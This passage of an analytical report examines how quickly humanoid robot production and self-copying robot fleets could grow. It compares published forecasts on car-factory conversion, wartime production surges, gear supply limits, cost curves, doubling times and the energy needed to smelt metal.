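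Strong demand wouldn't immediately remove the dependence on suppliers either. Chiang (2026), *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook*, reports that FANUC's orders across all its products rose by 37% to a record 282 billion yen in the quarter to June 2026. But the company raised its profit forecast for the year by only about 3%, as higher costs and supply bottlenecks held down profits.

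## How many robots could be made before robots build robots: Todd and Epoch AI

The payback estimates assume that robots can already build more robots. But people would have to make the first ones, and until there were enough robots to do much of that work, the number of robots would depend on how fast human-run factories could expand.

Todd points out in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that robot workers would add little at first, because factories can already hire plenty of people. Robots would make a large difference only once workers became hard to find. Sevilla and Edelman, researchers at Epoch AI, suggest on its podcast that 100,000 robots might be enough to speed up robot production substantially.

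That could be enough for final assembly. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff. Their suppliers would need many more. If a humanoid costs $9,000 to make, as Unitree's do, half of that ultimately goes to wages, and the average worker in the supply chain costs $20,000 a year, then making 10 million robots a year takes about 2.3 million people. If each robot works nearly around the clock and replaces two or three workers, about a million robots could do the same work. The wage share and the average wage are guesses, but a million seems a more realistic threshold than 100,000.

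### Turning car factories into robot factories

In a post on his Substack newsletter, Todd estimates how many robots the world's car factories could make if they switched. They produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg of machinery. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that half of the capacity carries over:

135 billion × 0.5 / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year

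He rounds this to a billion and thinks it might take less than five years, though he also says it could take much longer.

Shulman made a similar calculation in his interview with Patel. He started from 60 million cars a year and assumed no loss in converting car production to robots, which also gives about a billion human-sized robots a year. An industry ten times as large could make 10 billion a year and would be only about a third of today's economy. He thought that with AI directing the human workers, robots could be doing more physical work than people in less than a year.

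Todd's figures imply that factories could make more than nine robots in place of each car, which is the weakest step in the estimate. Weight roughly measures how much material a factory handles, but a robot has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. Todd compares the cost of making a $10,000 robot to the cost of making a car. If cost reflects the industrial effort involved, car factories could make about one robot in place of each car, or 90 million a year worldwide.

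Floor space gives nearly the same answer. Agility Robotics, an American company, wants to make 10,000 humanoids a year in its 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, compared with 0.1 vehicles in a car factory. The factory makes only 150 to 500 robots a year so far, so this density is a projection. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, also assumes one robot per car.

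A billion robots a year would be more realistic if robots were much cheaper. Shulman puts the car industry's revenue at over $2 trillion a year, which is about $2,000 for each of a billion robots. Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to that level, but robots from newly converted factories would probably cost much more at first.

Batteries look like a smaller problem. The world already makes about 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, according to Denain and Rivière, which is 2 kWh for each of a billion robots. That would run a robot for more than six hours at the 0.3 kW Todd gives for Tesla's Optimus. Battery production might have to double if people still wanted electric cars. Todd passes on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would need ten times today's lithium production, but that seems too high.

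### Can car makers work precisely enough?

One reader of Todd's estimate argued that cars are the wrong comparison because they tolerate large errors in assembly, while a humanoid's joints have to move within tight tolerances and each finished robot has to be calibrated as a whole. The reader compared this to surgical robots and the chambers used in chip making, which can cost millions of dollars, and expected the move from laboratory to factory to take 20 years. The reader also thought that factories usually stop because they run short of materials and parts, so converting the final assembly plant would solve only part of the problem.

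Unitree sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025 that cost an average of $9,000 each to make, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to million-dollar machines. Those robots are less capable than the ones Todd has in mind, but they have precise joints and are made on a production line. The point about suppliers is stronger. Figure reports that it has shown it can finish one Figure 03 per hour, and that its largest challenge was raising yield and shortening cycle times. It first had to improve the quality of incoming parts, which meant inspecting and qualifying hundreds of suppliers.

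American car makers faced a similar change when they began building aircraft in the Second World War. New Savanna's *How the US manufactured 300K airplanes for WWII in five years* (2024) quotes Brian Potter, who found that before the war an aircraft cost 30 to 40 times as much per pound to build as a car. Weight would therefore have been a poor guide to how many bombers a car factory could make.

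Precision was also a problem. When Ford started making B-24 bombers, engineers from the aircraft company Convair had to correct its work, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Ford's engineers were used to car fenders with oversized holes, which let workers adjust the fit by hand, but aluminium aircraft parts needed exact holes. Ford later became very good at making the bombers. General Motors also built naval fighters with Grumman, an experienced aircraft maker, as Jalopnik's *How Detroit's Aircraft Production Dream Crashed And Burned* recounts. These examples suggest that car makers could learn to build robots in a few years, especially with help from companies that already make them.

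### How fast production grew in wartime

The United States made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. Annual production grew 105-fold in those five years, an average of 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubled about every nine months.

Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would be a 100,000-fold increase, or tenfold every year. One commenter thought wartime experience made this plausible. Todd roughly agreed but noted that wartime production hadn't grown quite that fast. At the average rate that warplane production grew, reaching a billion robots a year would take about 12 years.

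Todd also considers what would happen if car factories couldn't convert. If robot production doubled every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years, it would reach a billion in about 17 years. At the 30% annual growth that he says many large companies have sustained, it would take 44 years. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times as fast as anything in history.

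Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything. They begin with how fast manufacturers are already increasing production.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
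| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the humanoid trend continued until 2031, manufacturers would make 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière consider this much more speculative than their other extrapolations because they doubt that the present pace is typical. They trust the quadruped trend more because companies already use quadrupeds for inspection and security.

They then ask how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. The table gives the growth in annual production before and after six such surges, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

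| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
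| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that excludes rubber at one end and drones at the other. In their scenario, robots become extremely useful at the end of 2027. By then they expect humanoid production to have reached 200,000 a year and to be doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that growth rate by 1.4 and 2.2 gives 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold annual growth. After three years, production would be between 9 and 34 million a year, close to the 10 to 30 million they report.

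The top of that range is optimistic. To get from 200,000 to 30 million in three years, production would have to grow 5.3-fold each year, faster than in any of the six cases. Even at the pace of synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, it would reach only 20 million. Wartime governments could also order whole industries to change what they made, which may be harder in peacetime. But a robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more investment than any of these products did.

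### Factories and precision gears

Denain and Rivière check these growth rates against the supply of parts and the time it takes to build factories. Tesla's Shanghai factory made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, although 10 to 12 months is more usual in China. New plants take much longer in the United States, but companies there can refit an existing car factory in 6 to 10 months.

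Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 of Tesla's largest plants. It would take about 40,000 people to build them. The American aircraft industry had 175 million square feet at its wartime peak, so one country could plausibly build this much within a few years. The supply of parts is a tighter limit than factory space.

The scarcest parts are the reducers. A reducer lowers a motor's speed and increases its turning force, or torque. Robots need them because electric motors spin fast with little torque, while a joint such as the knee has to move slowly and lift a heavy load. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, of three main types. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the hips. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers fit into wrists and fingers.

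The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids at six each. It also makes about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which set the same limit at four per humanoid. The table shows how many humanoids current production of each part could supply, and how much that production would have to grow for 10 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids per year | Growth needed for 10 million |
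|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
| Ball screws and lead screws | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

These limits are calculated as if nobody else bought the parts, which makes them too high in one respect, since industrial arms and other machines also need reducers. However, public data on some parts are so poor that the true supply is probably larger than the estimates.

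More dexterous hands would lower the limit. Current strain wave production implies about 12 strain wave gears per humanoid, out of 22 reducers in total. If better hands tripled the total and all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, current production would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Finger gears are also much smaller than the others, so existing suppliers might need new equipment to make them.

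Manufacturers can expand reducer production much more easily than chip production. Reducers need tolerances in micrometres, a thousand times larger than the nanometre tolerances of chips, and can be made without a clean room. Denain and Rivière expect reducer production to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

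### Production in 2030, and the gap from Todd's estimate

Denain and Rivière give these ranges for annual production at the end of 2030, three years into the imagined surge, taking both factories and parts into account.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Possible but difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
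| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the growth rates alone suggest because building factories would take up much of 2028. Drone makers could increase output sooner. Ukrainian producers expanded from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year without waiting for large factories.

These figures are annual production rates, not fleet sizes. If humanoid production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million a year, manufacturers would make 4.5 to 7.5 million robots over the three years. A slow start would reduce that total, but the fleet would probably still exceed the roughly one million robots needed to affect production significantly.

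Todd's 840 million a year is over a hundred times the middle of the plausible range for humanoids. Much of the gap comes from his assumption of nine robots per car, since at one per car his figure falls to 90 million. Todd also allows five years instead of three. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year for two more years, as American warplane production did on average, 5 to 10 million humanoids would become roughly 30 to 60 million. The estimates would then differ by a factor of two or three, which is small for calculations this rough.

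The remaining difference is mostly about suppliers. Todd assumes that if car factories can convert, suppliers will make enough parts for them, while Denain and Rivière count the parts. Counting parts is more reliable for the first three years, when a shortage of gears could leave a converted car factory idle. After five years or more, suppliers would have had time to build several rounds of new factories, so the total capacity of the car industry becomes more relevant.

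### Do the robots need better bodies or better brains?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects a slower expansion. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a dialogue with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. The prototype would need all the physical abilities of a person, and Lee doesn't think today's humanoids are close.

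Cotra replied that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. These aren't very useful yet, but she thinks they lack intelligence more than physical ability. She asked whether it would be right to extrapolate once production of good enough bodies was clearly doubling every year.

Cotra's and Lee's positions are numerically closer than they sound. If humanoid production doubled every year from its 2025 level and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2040. That is 12 to 15 years from 2025, well within Lee's range. They disagree mainly about whether that period has already begun.

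Lee accepted that production and costs become fairly predictable once growth starts, but said repairs are a separate problem. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out isn't worth buying, however many the factory can make. Lee cited Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't widespread. That is a useful warning about demand, although a robot that could do most manual jobs would be worth far more than a delivery robot.

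Other forecasters expect much faster growth. Sevilla and Edelman guess that going from 10,000 robots to 100 million might take three years, which is 22-fold growth every year. They base this on budgets. At $100,000 each, $100 billion buys a million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million. Spending on that scale would help, but no wartime programme in the table grew even a quarter as fast.

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI manages the expansion of robot production. In one version, factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In the other, companies begin converting a tenth of American car factories in February 2028, enough to make about 100,000 robots a month, and production is forecast to reach a million a month by the middle of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that factories are converted about five times faster than in the Second World War, because AI can instruct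 each worker and track every supplier.

A million a month is 12 million a year, just above Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoids. The scenario's total also includes vehicles and specialised factory equipment, so the number isn't extreme, but reaching it within months would be. That would leave little time to build gear factories, even if AI removed every delay in planning and management.

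### How the starting fleet sets the date

Suppose that people have made a million capable robots and that the fleet then doubles every year without further help. A billion is a thousand times as many, which takes just under ten doublings:

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings, or 10 years

The table gives the number of years to a billion robots for other starting fleets and doubling times.

| Starting fleet | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
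|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 1 million | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10 million | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 100 million | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

A starting fleet ten times as large needs 3.3 fewer doublings to reach a given size. The hundredfold gap between Todd's and Epoch AI's figures therefore changes when the fleet reaches that size by between six and seven years if it doubles annually, and by about three years if it doubles every six months.

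Ten years is probably too long an estimate for a fleet of a million robots to reach a billion, because human-run factories would keep making robots after robots began to build robots. Suppose these factories made H robots a year while the existing fleet grew at a rate g. Their future output would have nearly the same effect as adding H/g robots to the starting fleet. With H at 5 million and a one-year doubling time, g is 0.69 and H/g is about 7.2 million. The fleet would then grow almost as if it had started with 8.2 million robots, and it would reach a billion in seven years.

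The starting fleet could also be larger than the number of capable robots made so far. If Cotra is right that intelligence is the main thing today's humanoids lack, better software could make many of the humanoids built by then useful almost at once. If their hands and joints aren't good enough, as Lee believes, the fleet would start near zero when a better body goes into production. The older robots would still have helped, because gear makers and other suppliers would already have expanded to build them.

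## Falling robot costs and the speed of later doublings

The last table assumes that every doubling of the fleet takes the same time. But robots should get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If nothing else limited growth, halving the cost of copying the fleet would halve its doubling time, so growth would speed up as the fleet got larger.

### How costs fall with experience

The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of aeroplanes fell by 20% each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubled, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) recounts. Other industries have similar experience curves. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) also gives 20% as a common value, with broad variation. After n doublings,

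unit cost = starting cost × 0.8ⁿ

The cost halves after about 3.1 doublings and falls roughly tenfold after ten.

In his Substack post, Todd applies this curve to a $100,000 humanoid. A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings, which would bring the cost down to about $10,000, roughly what a car costs to make. Todd adds that a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the materials in a car, so it might eventually cost $1,000, or $2,000 if the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

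Reaching a price of $2,000 on the curve alone would take 17.5 doublings, or about 185,000 times as much production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets a similar result, a 97.5% fall after 16.6 doublings, which would cut a $100,000 price to $2,500.

These figures depend heavily on the 20% rate. Todd cites estimates of 5 to 40% for other industries. After ten doublings, the $100,000 robot would cost $60,000 at a 5% rate and $600 at 40%. The curve also applies only once a product is on the market. Before then, costs may rise, and most humanoids are still close to that stage.

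### What has happened to robot costs so far

The best-known figure for falling humanoid costs is 40% in one year. Davidson and Hadshar attribute it to Goldman Sachs, which had previously forecast falls of 15 to 20% a year. Goldman Sachs (2024) describes a 40% reduction in the cost of a robot's parts. The bank published this in January 2024, when hardly anyone was selling humanoids, so the figure is weak evidence of a lasting trend. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) dates the same fall to 2025, so readers could mistake it for a second year of rapid decline.

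A 40% fall in robot costs per year is different from a 40% fall per doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production doubled twice in a year when costs fell 40%, costs fell by 23% per doubling. The difference matters when a fleet's growth speeds up. If costs fall 20% per doubling, robots get 20% cheaper in a year when cumulative production doubles once, and 93% cheaper in a year when it doubles every month.

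It is hard to tell from past data whether costs fell because of production or simply with time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) explains that when cumulative production grows exponentially, costs can fall at a steady rate both per year and per doubling of production. If robots got cheaper mainly because researchers elsewhere improved chips and batteries, building robots faster would lower costs less than the curve implies.

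Price falls can also reflect smaller robots or lower profits. RethinkX reports that one leading maker's average price fell from roughly $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. These figures closely match Unitree's. Unitree's production cost per robot fell by only about a sixth, even though many of the later robots were much smaller.

Unitree's costs don't give a clear learning rate either. Between 2024 and 2025 its average production cost fell by 24%, while the total number of humanoids it had sold since 2023 rose from 417 to 5,632. That is 3.8 doublings, so the cost fell by 7% per doubling. But if we also count robot dogs, Unitree's relevant experience may have doubled only once, which would make the rate 24%.

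ARK Invest, an American investment firm, is far more optimistic, estimating that robot costs halve with every doubling. Davidson and Hadshar include this estimate in their comparison but note that the firm provides no raw data. If costs did halve each time, Todd's ten doublings would cut the cost of a $100,000 humanoid to about $100, which is probably less than the cost of its metal.

Most forecasters expect a slower decline. The table uses figures from Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*, Yicai Global's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* and Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035*.

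| Forecaster | Measure | Starting figure | Forecast | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDTechEx | Selling price | $114,700 in 2024 | $37,000 in 2030 | 17% |
| Bain | Parts | $40,000 to $50,000 | $10,000 to $20,000 in 2035 | 9 to 11% |
| Bank of America | Parts, mostly Chinese | $35,000 at the end of 2025 | $13,000 to $17,000 in 2030–2035 | At least 13% for five years |

All three starting figures are far above Unitree's $9,000, presumably because the forecasters have more capable robots in mind. Bain bases its forecast partly on electric and hybrid cars in China, whose parts became 50 to 60% cheaper in a decade.

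We can convert Bain's forecast into a fall per doubling by using Goldman Sachs's forecast that shipments would reach 1.4 million humanoids a year by 2035. Growing from the 16,000 made in 2025 to that level takes about 6.5 doublings of annual production, so Bain's 60 to 70% decline would be 13 to 17% per doubling. This check is rough, since Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) warns that the banks' market forecasts differ so widely that they hardly seem to describe the same industry. Still, a 20% fall per doubling looks reasonable for humanoids, though perhaps slightly optimistic.

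### From a one-year doubling to hours

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves to estimate how much a self-copying fleet would speed up. They have no trustworthy curve for robots, so they collect estimates from other industries. The last column below shows their figures as cost reductions per doubling.

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7 to 50% |
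| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24 to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13 to 29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7 to 29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% |

The figures for chips, agriculture and the whole economy are based on doublings of research spending instead of units produced. Davidson and Hadshar think this is roughly reasonable, because a fleet twice as large would provide twice the data and twice as many chances to experiment. They treat chips as an outlier and expect the fleet to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

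Suppose it takes three doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, of the time of the one before. If the first takes a year, the next take 9.5 months, 7.6 months and 6 months. Even an endless series of doublings would fit into

1 / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 4.8 years

The table compares three rates within Davidson and Hadshar's range.

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Length of the 10th doubling | Length of the 30th doubling | Total for an endless series |
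|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 0.06 seconds | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.5 months | 11 hours | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 3.4 months | 6.6 days | 7.7 years |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the Earth could support about 100 trillion humanoids, assuming that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet and need 100 watts each, like a human body. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids had been made when they wrote, so the fleet could grow a billionfold, which is 30 doublings. They conclude that by the 30th, the doubling time would fall to a few days on conservative assumptions, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the most aggressive case.

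### Where the extrapolation breaks down

Endless doublings within five years would mean infinitely many robots on a finite planet, so at least one assumption must fail before then. Several would fail long before the fleet reached 10¹⁴ robots.

By Davidson and Hadshar's amortisation rule, halving the cost of robots cuts the doubling time by less than half, because the cost of the factories has to be recovered sooner when the fleet grows faster. Once factories make up most of the cost, the doubling time falls only with the square root of cost. In the middle case, 30 doublings cut all costs a thousandfold. That would reduce the doubling time to 8 days if factories make up 10% of a robot's cost today, or 11 days if they make up 21%. If the doubling time were simply proportional to cost, it would fall to about nine hours.

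Delays also stop the doubling time from shrinking in proportion to cost. Suppose three months always pass between paying for a robot and putting it to work, and the first doubling still takes a year. The lag formula from the first section then gives about 17 days for the 30th doubling instead of 11 hours, and all 30 doublings take about seven years instead of just under five. The total time for an endless series of doublings also becomes infinite, because later doublings shorten too slowly. AI could shorten the lag, but the robot cost curve can't be used to estimate by how much.

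The materials in a robot set a floor on its cost. A thousandfold fall would bring a $100,000 robot down to $100. Raw metal might get cheaper too, but only up to a point, because making it takes energy. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder finds that the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the minimum energy that physics allows. Those ratios have barely changed in decades.

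This creates a problem for doubling times of hours at 10¹⁴ robots. Suppose an 80 kg robot is half steel and half aluminium. At Binder's figures of 13 and 76 megajoules per kilogram, making the metal takes about 3,600 megajoules. A 100-watt robot would take more than 13 months to use that much energy, so even if the whole fleet stopped work and used all its power to make metal, it would need that long to make enough for a second fleet. At the physical minimum energy for both metals, it would still need more than five months.

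Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that growth has to slow as the fleet approaches the limits of matter and energy. Doublings that take days would have to come earlier, while the fleet was small compared with its power supply. With the same total power, a trillion robots could make the metal for another trillion in about four days, but the fleet would first have to build that power supply.

### Steel mills learn more slowly than robot makers

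The number of humanoid robots ever made is easy to double at first because manufacturers have made so few. Going from 100,000 to 10 million robots takes 6.6 doublings, and people could make them all before the fleet began to copy itself. In the middle case, this increase alone would cut the fleet's doubling time from a year to less than three months.

Most of what a robot fleet needs comes from older industries. Suppose that past steel production equals 30 years of output at today's rate. If annual output then doubled every year, cumulative production would still take almost four and a half years to double for the first time. A new industry could double its cumulative production more than four times in that period. Steel's cumulative production would later double about once a year too, but each doubling might save little because the process is already so efficient.

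The same problem arises inside the robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* attributes most of the non-actuator cost of a humanoid's parts to sensors, computing, structure and batteries. Many of these come from industries that already produce in large volumes. If actuators were half the cost of a $100,000 robot and got 20% cheaper per doubling while other costs stayed the same, ten doublings would reduce the total only to $55,000. This is pessimistic, because batteries and chips are getting cheaper anyway, but it shows that applying one cost curve to the whole robot can overstate how much its cost will fall.

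Davidson and Hadshar call this a big uncertainty in their extrapolation. If one type of factory or machine improves slowly and has no good substitute, it could hold back growth. Since robots are a small part of Binder's automated economy, its doubling time would depend much more on how quickly mills, machine tools and power stations improved.

### Would a more intelligent AI learn faster?

One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's forum post thought their curves were too pessimistic because they come from human industries. The reader argued that a superintelligent AI would need fewer experiments and less hands-on experience, so it should need fewer doublings to halve the cost.

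One of the authors replied that such an AI might learn ten times as much from each robot but would then improve at the same rate per doubling as people do. If human engineers would need a fleet of 100 billion robots to reach monthly doublings, the AI would need 10 billion. In the middle case, this tenfold advantage equals 3.3 doublings of the fleet and cuts the doubling time roughly in half.

The reader then asked whether a robot company run by mediocre ten-year-olds with rich parents would reach the same cost as Tesla after making ten times as many robots. The author thought the company would more likely get stuck, unable to make a robot that worked or to make one cheaply. This supports the reader's argument, because adult engineers might get stuck too, and the AI's advantage would then keep growing. The author accepted this and suggested that better research methods might let AI learn as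 much as 10,000 times more per robot. If so, the doubling time would fall about 22-fold, from a year to 17 days.

Faster learning could let the fleet reach such doubling speeds years earlier. It would also help AI design robots that use less metal and factories that are quicker to build, but it can't reduce the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of aluminium.

### Weekly doublings and living things

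Davidson and MacAskill discussed the case for weekly doublings, and the limits that natural resources might impose, on Forethought's *ForeCast* podcast in January 2026. They describe three phases: AI first directs human workers, then self-copying machines take over, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Weekly doublings are about 52 times as fast as yearly ones. On the simple curve, starting from 100,000 robots, the fleet would reach that speed at about 14 billion robots in the middle case. It would reach it at 5 million if costs halved with every doubling, and at about 40 trillion if costs took five doublings to halve.

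Biology offers some evidence that such speeds are possible. Davidson and Hadshar point out that fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days, while rats take about six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that duckweed doubles its mass in less than 48 hours and one species of bacterium reproduces in under ten minutes.

Davidson and Hadshar first treated days or weeks as an upper limit on how fast robots could double. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, so animals such as fruit flies should give a lower limit. The author conceded that "upper bound" was wrong but said the true limit could be faster or slower, because fruit flies can't rebuild an economy. Fruit flies also eat food that other organisms have made, while robots would have to mine and refine their own materials. Duckweed is a fairer comparison in that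 respect, since it grows from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, but it doesn't have to smelt metal.

A third reader proposed combining the two approaches. Engineered organisms the size of fruit flies would multiply for about 100 days and then merge into 10 billion large biological robots. The author doubted that millions of small organisms could merge, since metamorphosis changes only one animal at a time and larger, more complex animals reproduce more slowly. It is also unclear how such creatures would take instructions from an AI.

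Binder's engineering estimate is better evidence for doublings in weeks, because it uses known physical methods. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder designs a solar power system that needs to last only one year. The panels are thin plastic film unrolled on the ground and held down with steel staples, and batteries made largely of iron ore store power for the night. With 1,000 km power lines, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. After allowing for the factories and delays, Binder estimates that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month.

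The design depends on some technology that nobody has yet used at scale, including a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would need to last a year. It also covers only energy. In Binder's model of an economy with present technology, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder expects better technology to ease the limits on mining and smelting, but thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to multiply because they need longer supply chains and more precise manufacturing.

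## How the answer changes with each assumption

Published estimates of how fast robots could multiply range from weeks to years, although most assume similar robots. The table leaves out the forecasts by Todd and Epoch AI because people make the robots in them.

| Estimate | Robot cost | Output a year | Payback time | Stated doubling time | What it includes besides the robot | What the robot can do |
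|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman, interviewed by Patel | $50,000 | $200,000 to $300,000 | 2 to 3 months | Under a year, later months | Factories paid for in one year, offset by falling costs | The job of an excellent factory worker, without stopping |
| Davidson and Hadshar, payback method | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | About a year or less | Factories and hurried construction, offset by cheap AI thinking | All physical work, with six times a worker's yearly output |
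| Davidson and Hadshar, manufacturing method | Ignored | – | – | About a year or less | All manufacturing plant, but no mines or power stations | All physical work |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot alone | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | None | Nothing | A person's work, day and night |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, whole economy | $30,000 | $280,000 | – | About a year, or 15 to 36 months with delays and consumption | Every industry's plant and materials, plus public infrastructure | The work of four full-time employees |

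Estimates of the doubling time range from weeks to years mostly because they differ in what the fleet has to copy along with the robots. The next table compares Binder's $30,000 robot with Davidson and Hadshar's $100,000 robot. The factory row assumes that a robot's share of the factory makes up a tenth of its cost. The last row uses Binder's model, with computing costs raised in proportion to the robot's cost. No row includes construction delays.

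| What has to double | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robots alone | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| Robots and the factories that make them | 3.3 months | 7 months |
| The whole industrial economy, running around the clock | 11 months | 12.5 months |

If only robots have to double, the cheaper robot multiplies about three and a half times as fast. If everything has to double, including the steel mills, the cheaper robot shortens the doubling time by only six weeks, and the estimate is about a year at either price. Leaving out the steel mills can change the estimate by a factor of ten even when the robot price stays the same.

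In Binder's model, a tenfold increase in robot and chip costs cuts the growth rate by about 40%, so he goes too far in writing that even an increase of that size would not affect growth significantly.

### How good a robot has to be

All these estimates assume very capable robots. To see what happens with worse ones, we can return to the simple formula from the first section, in which wear reduces the growth rate:

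g = V / P − 1 / L

Davidson and Hadshar value a year of work by one person, at one shift a day, at $40,000. A robot that works two shifts a day at half human speed therefore also produces $40,000 a year. The table gives the fleet's doubling time for other speeds and hours, ignoring upkeep and factories.

| Speed and hours | Output a year | $100,000 robot that lasts 5 years | $100,000 robot that lasts 3 years | $30,000 robot that lasts 5 years |
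|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice human speed, three shifts | $240,000 | 3.8 months | 4 months | 1.1 months |
| Human speed, three shifts | $120,000 | 8.3 months | 9.6 months | 2.2 months |
| Half speed, three shifts | $60,000 | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| Half speed, two shifts | $40,000 | 3.5 years | 10.4 years | 7.3 months |
| 30% speed, two shifts | $24,000 | 17 years | Shrinks | 14 months |
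| 30% speed, one shift | $12,000 | Shrinks | Shrinks | 3.5 years |

If the $100,000 robot that lasts five years works at half human speed on two shifts instead of twice human speed on three, it produces a sixth as much and the fleet takes eleven times as long to double. The doubling time changes more than output does because the robots wear out at the same rate in both cases. A fifth of the fleet fails each year, and replacing those robots takes $20,000 of output for each robot in the fleet, which is a twelfth of what the faster robot produces in a year but half of what the slower one does.

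A robot has to produce more than its own cost before it fails, so one that costs $100,000 and lasts five years has to produce more than $20,000 a year, or half of a full-time worker's output. If it lasts three years, it has to produce $33,000 a year, or 83% of a worker's output. A $30,000 robot that lasts five years needs only 15%. Upkeep of $10,000 a year raises the requirement for the five-year $100,000 robot from half of a worker's output to three quarters.

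Aitu's humanoids work at roughly a quarter of human speed in garment factories. At that speed, a robot working one shift would do $10,000 worth of work a year at Davidson and Hadshar's wage. So if each robot lasted five years, the fleet would shrink unless robots cost less than $50,000 each.

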